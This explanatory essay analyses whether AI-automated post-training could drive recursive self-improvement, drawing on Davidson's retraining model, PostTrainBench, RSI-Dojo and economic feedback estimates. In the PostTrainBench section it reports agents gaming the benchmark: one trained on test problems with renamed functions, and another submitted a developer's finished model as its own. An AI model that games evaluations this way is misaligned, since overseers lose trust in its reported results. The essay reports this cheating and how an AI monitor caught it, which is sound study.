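Tom Davidson tries to estimate the delay in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He asks how many times software efficiency must double, once AI has fully automated AI research, before the pace of progress doubles. His median estimate, leaving out training time, is about five, though he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

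With training included, the overall pace doubles only if research and training both take half as long. A company can halve its training time by using one doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. That doubling doesn't make the model smarter, so the number of doublings needed rises from five to six and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, the number rises to two, so the proportional delay from retraining is largest where progress would have been fastest. The calculation assumes that companies can spread a shorter run over enough chips. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

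Davidson also built a toy model in which training runs have had no time to get shorter. He assumes that AI has just automated AI research, that the last training run took 100 days, and that software efficiency doubles about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half of the training compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuous training. Without retraining, all the compute goes to research and every improvement takes effect immediately. The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite in the model, though in reality they would reach some other limit sooner.

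| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson's main example is the row with three doublings, where retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. His median of five doublings would be slower still. The delay is so much larger than 20% because training is still slow when research suddenly becomes fast. If automation arrives gradually, companies will shorten their runs along the way, and the smaller estimate is more accurate.

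He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or there are large gains from post-training and running models more efficiently. He does not model those gains, but o1, o3 and R1 show that post-training gains can be large. If such gains continued, a loop that relied on eight-day reinforcement-learning runs would have delays much closer to those in the "no retraining" column.

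### Forty-five rounds a year, or four

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about eight days, so 45 such runs would fit in a year, compared with fewer than four runs of 100 days. If each of the 45 runs made AI systems 5% more productive at research, they would be nine times as productive by the end of the year. Each 100-day run would have to increase productivity by about 80% to match that.

The number of rounds matters much less if the gains shrink. Suppose the first round adds 50% and each later round adds half the percentage gain of the one before. Productivity reaches 2.37 times its starting value after eight rounds and 2.38 times after 45, so the last 37 rounds add almost nothing. Diminishing returns to RL compute and the limits of the base model both suggest that repeated rounds on one base would look more like this than like steady 5% gains.

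A round also includes the experiments that come before the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. At that ratio, an eight-day run would come with another 72 days of experiments on the same machines, and a company with a fixed stock of chips could complete four or five rounds a year. Reusing an old recipe would save most of this time, but the company would then be adding RL compute rather than finding improvements.

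Short rounds could still help a loop that includes pretraining, because a company can develop recipes on an old model while it trains a new one, as DeepSeek did. With enough spare chips, it could complete up to twelve eight-day runs in the 100 days it takes to train the new base model.

### What a loop needs beyond one large gain

*From Grind to Grasp* offers a useful test. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a system produces a recursive gain if it helps make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems. For a loop on a fixed base model, that comes down to three requirements:

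- The improved model must help to produce better problems, better checks or better training methods for the next round.
- The gains must extend to the work of AI research, which includes writing and debugging large programs, reading results and choosing experiments.
- The experiments must fit the available compute, because the scenario assumes no extra hardware.

For o1, o3 and R1, human researchers selected the problems, wrote the scoring rules, designed the training recipes and decided when to stop. Models did help train other models. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's solutions to train R1 and an internal R1 model to train V3, and Mistral used one trained model to grade the difficulty of problems for another. This is feedback, but most technologies have some, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. No one has shown that R1 made DeepSeek's next improvement easier to find. OpenAI improved o3 over o1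 by using about ten times more RL compute, whereas a feedback loop should make the next gain take less work.

The gains were also largest in contest mathematics, which matters less for AI research than software engineering does. The early version of o3 is better evidence for a feedback loop than R1, since it improved far more on real software issues and learned to use tools.

### Models that write their own problems

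In 2025, two groups tested whether a model can supply its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model write and solve small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or writing a program that fits given inputs and outputs. The model received a higher reward for writing harder puzzles, but none for puzzles it always or never solved, and its answers were checked by running the code. This training used no human-written problems and raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by about 10 points. A 3-billion-parameter version levelled off early, while the larger ones were still improving.

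*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to mathematics problems whose answers no program could check. One copy of a model wrote problems, and another solved them. The researchers treated the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. A model trained this way learns its own mistakes on the problems it usually gets wrong, which are the ones it has most to learn from.

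Problems a model writes for itself can therefore keep it training at the edge of its ability, as long as the answers are checked by something outside the model, such as running code, rather than by a majority vote among the model's own answers. Both experiments used Qwen models, which in other studies improved even when the rewards were random, so part of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the models already had. Neither experiment shows that a better model invents a better training method.

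### Agents that post-train other models

A more direct test is to have an AI agent, a model that can run commands and edit files by itself for hours, do the post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, one benchmark to improve, internet access and ten hours on a single GPU, and let them choose their own data and methods. It repeated this for seven benchmarks and four base models with up to 4 billion parameters each.

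The table shows average scores in percent for the best agent in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GSM8K tests school word problems, HumanEval tests short programming tasks, and BFCL tests function calls. The overall score gives harder benchmarks more weight.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model shown a few examples | After the agent's training | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
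| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| All seven | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Except on function calling, ten hours of training by the agent did little or no better than putting a few examples in the prompt. On AIME, where reinforcement learning produced the largest gains of 2024 and 2025, the agent's training did no better than a good prompt. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent can reach about 30% overall just by teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers.

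Agents also rarely used reinforcement learning, and all of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried GRPO, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The tight budget is a partial excuse, since R1-Zero's training took about 10,000 times as many GPU-hours, though on a far larger model. Developers also had much more compute for their own versions, but the agents could still beat those versions on narrow targets. One run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version, which had to be good at many other things too.

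The scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled that within about six months. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8% on a revised benchmark designed to make cheating harder. That is slightly above the level that Rank and colleagues thought better formatting could explain, but far below the developers' 51%.

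Gao and colleagues then trained a model to be better at post-training, the step a loop would have to repeat. They had stronger models attempt 281 post-training tasks, kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and improved the target model, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on those sessions. Its score on the revised benchmark rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same set-up. The fine-tuned Qwen model improved the target model in 26 of 28 cases, up from 11 before fine-tuning.

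This is a large gain in a research skill from a small amount of post-training, but it came from imitating stronger models. It therefore shows how a weaker model can catch up, not how the strongest one could get further ahead. The trained agent also improved only models of at most 4 billion parameters, not a successor to itself, and Gao and colleagues say that they did not close the feedback loop. Contest mathematics remained a weak point. The teachers' attempts at hard mathematical tasks rarely produced an improvement, so the filter kept few of them.

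Even within a single session, many training rounds did not improve the result. GPT-5.5 improved its result in 21% of its rounds, the newly trained model in 35%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the strongest model in the comparison, in 49%.

Some agents raised their scores by cheating. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for violations, and it flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test material. In one case, the agent had copied test problems and changed the function names. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave up on a failed run and submitted Alibaba's finished model instead. In a loop, the effects of cheating would carry over, because the next round would start from a model that only appeared to be better. Gao and colleagues' results show how much checks matter. On a shorter version of the benchmark, training on sessions that had passed both of their filters gave a score of 53, compared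 with 31 for the bad-habits filter alone and 26 for the results filter alone.

### The price of practice at research

Reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills it trains, so a model may need practice on research tasks to become good at research. A later article from Forethought accepts that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. Companies might have to build training environments for most parts of AI research before they could automate it. Each environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a check that scores the result.

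Experts are expensive. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. Mercor, which supplies such experts, reportedly had annualised revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, though not all of that pays for expert work on frontier models. As a hypothetical example, if each research environment took an expert 40 hours to build at $150 an hour, 10,000 environments would cost $60 million. That is about 200 times what DeepSeek spent on R1's post-training, but the largest companies could afford it.

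AI agents can already do some of this work. Gao and colleagues used them to build tasks from papers at seven research conferences and an existing collection of tests. The agents found the data, installed the software and confirmed that the scoring worked. Of the 547 candidate tasks, 281 made it into the final set. But people had already collected the data and decided what to measure, so the tasks give little practice in deciding what is worth studying.

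Running the attempts may cost more than building the tasks. In DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning used more than five million attempts. If each attempt were a ten-hour research task on one GPU, the total would be 50 million GPU-hours, almost 20 times as many as V3-Base's pretraining. Companies would have to train on far fewer attempts or much shorter tasks. Eight-day rounds are possible because a model can finish a mathematics problem in minutes, so a loop that trained on real research tasks would be much slower.

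Forethought argues that data shortages would slow an explosion but not prevent acceleration. Companies now get good data by drawing on what human experts know. Once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to construct better data themselves, which is harder. But this makes every later step harder by about the same proportion. If the next two steps would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and one and a half, and the second would still be faster. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the total time.

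The argument depends on the burden staying proportional, but it might grow disproportionately because more advanced research tasks tend to take longer to attempt and their results are harder to judge. Forethought's reply also concerns the period after AI matches people at AI research. A loop on a fixed base model would have to start before then, and Forethought considers data bottlenecks plausible in that earlier period and says in the same article that they could cause a significant delay.

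It treats compute as the more serious threat. Some better algorithms work only with larger training runs, so software might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. Economists describe the returns to research with a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. In the standard model, Davidson's median of five doublings corresponds to an r of about 1.25. Halving that gives about 0.6, so progress would slow down.

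### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI researchers were using AI agents heavily. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Spending and lines of code measure how much people use the tools, and both can rise far more than the pace of discovery does.

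Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human labour. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another grows by 1%. They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain of the three, so they calculate the minimum needed to keep growth steady as improvements become harder to find. Each index point must make research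 at least 15% more productive, so that doubling efficiency also roughly doubles research effort.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had increased their productivity fourfold. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit of AI tools was not clearly above zero, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and they also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling would be about 4% per point.

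The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate in which software efficiency, including post-training, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold survey result would then exceed the threshold, but the METR result would still fall below it. So the finding that the loop was too weak in 2026 is perhaps 85% likely to be right. Two members of the Cunningham team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The effect of each index point also seems to be growing as models take over larger parts of the work.

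Anthropic's own assessment is consistent with the calculation. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reports no sustained twofold acceleration, which does not rule out a smaller speed-up.

AI also helps with some parts of research much more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and so far the agents have mostly found the easier improvements. Suppose two necessary parts of building a model each take 50 units of compute. If agents make one part ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if that part needed no compute, the total would still be 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part AI can't improve holds it back.

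They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in elicitation. New model architectures are harder because the only convincing test is often an expensive training run. A loop on a fixed base model would therefore begin with the work that suits AI agents best, but much of that work draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. A temporary speedup is more likely than sustained acceleration. There is perhaps a 10% chance that AI-led post-training could keep progress accelerating for a full year on a single base model.
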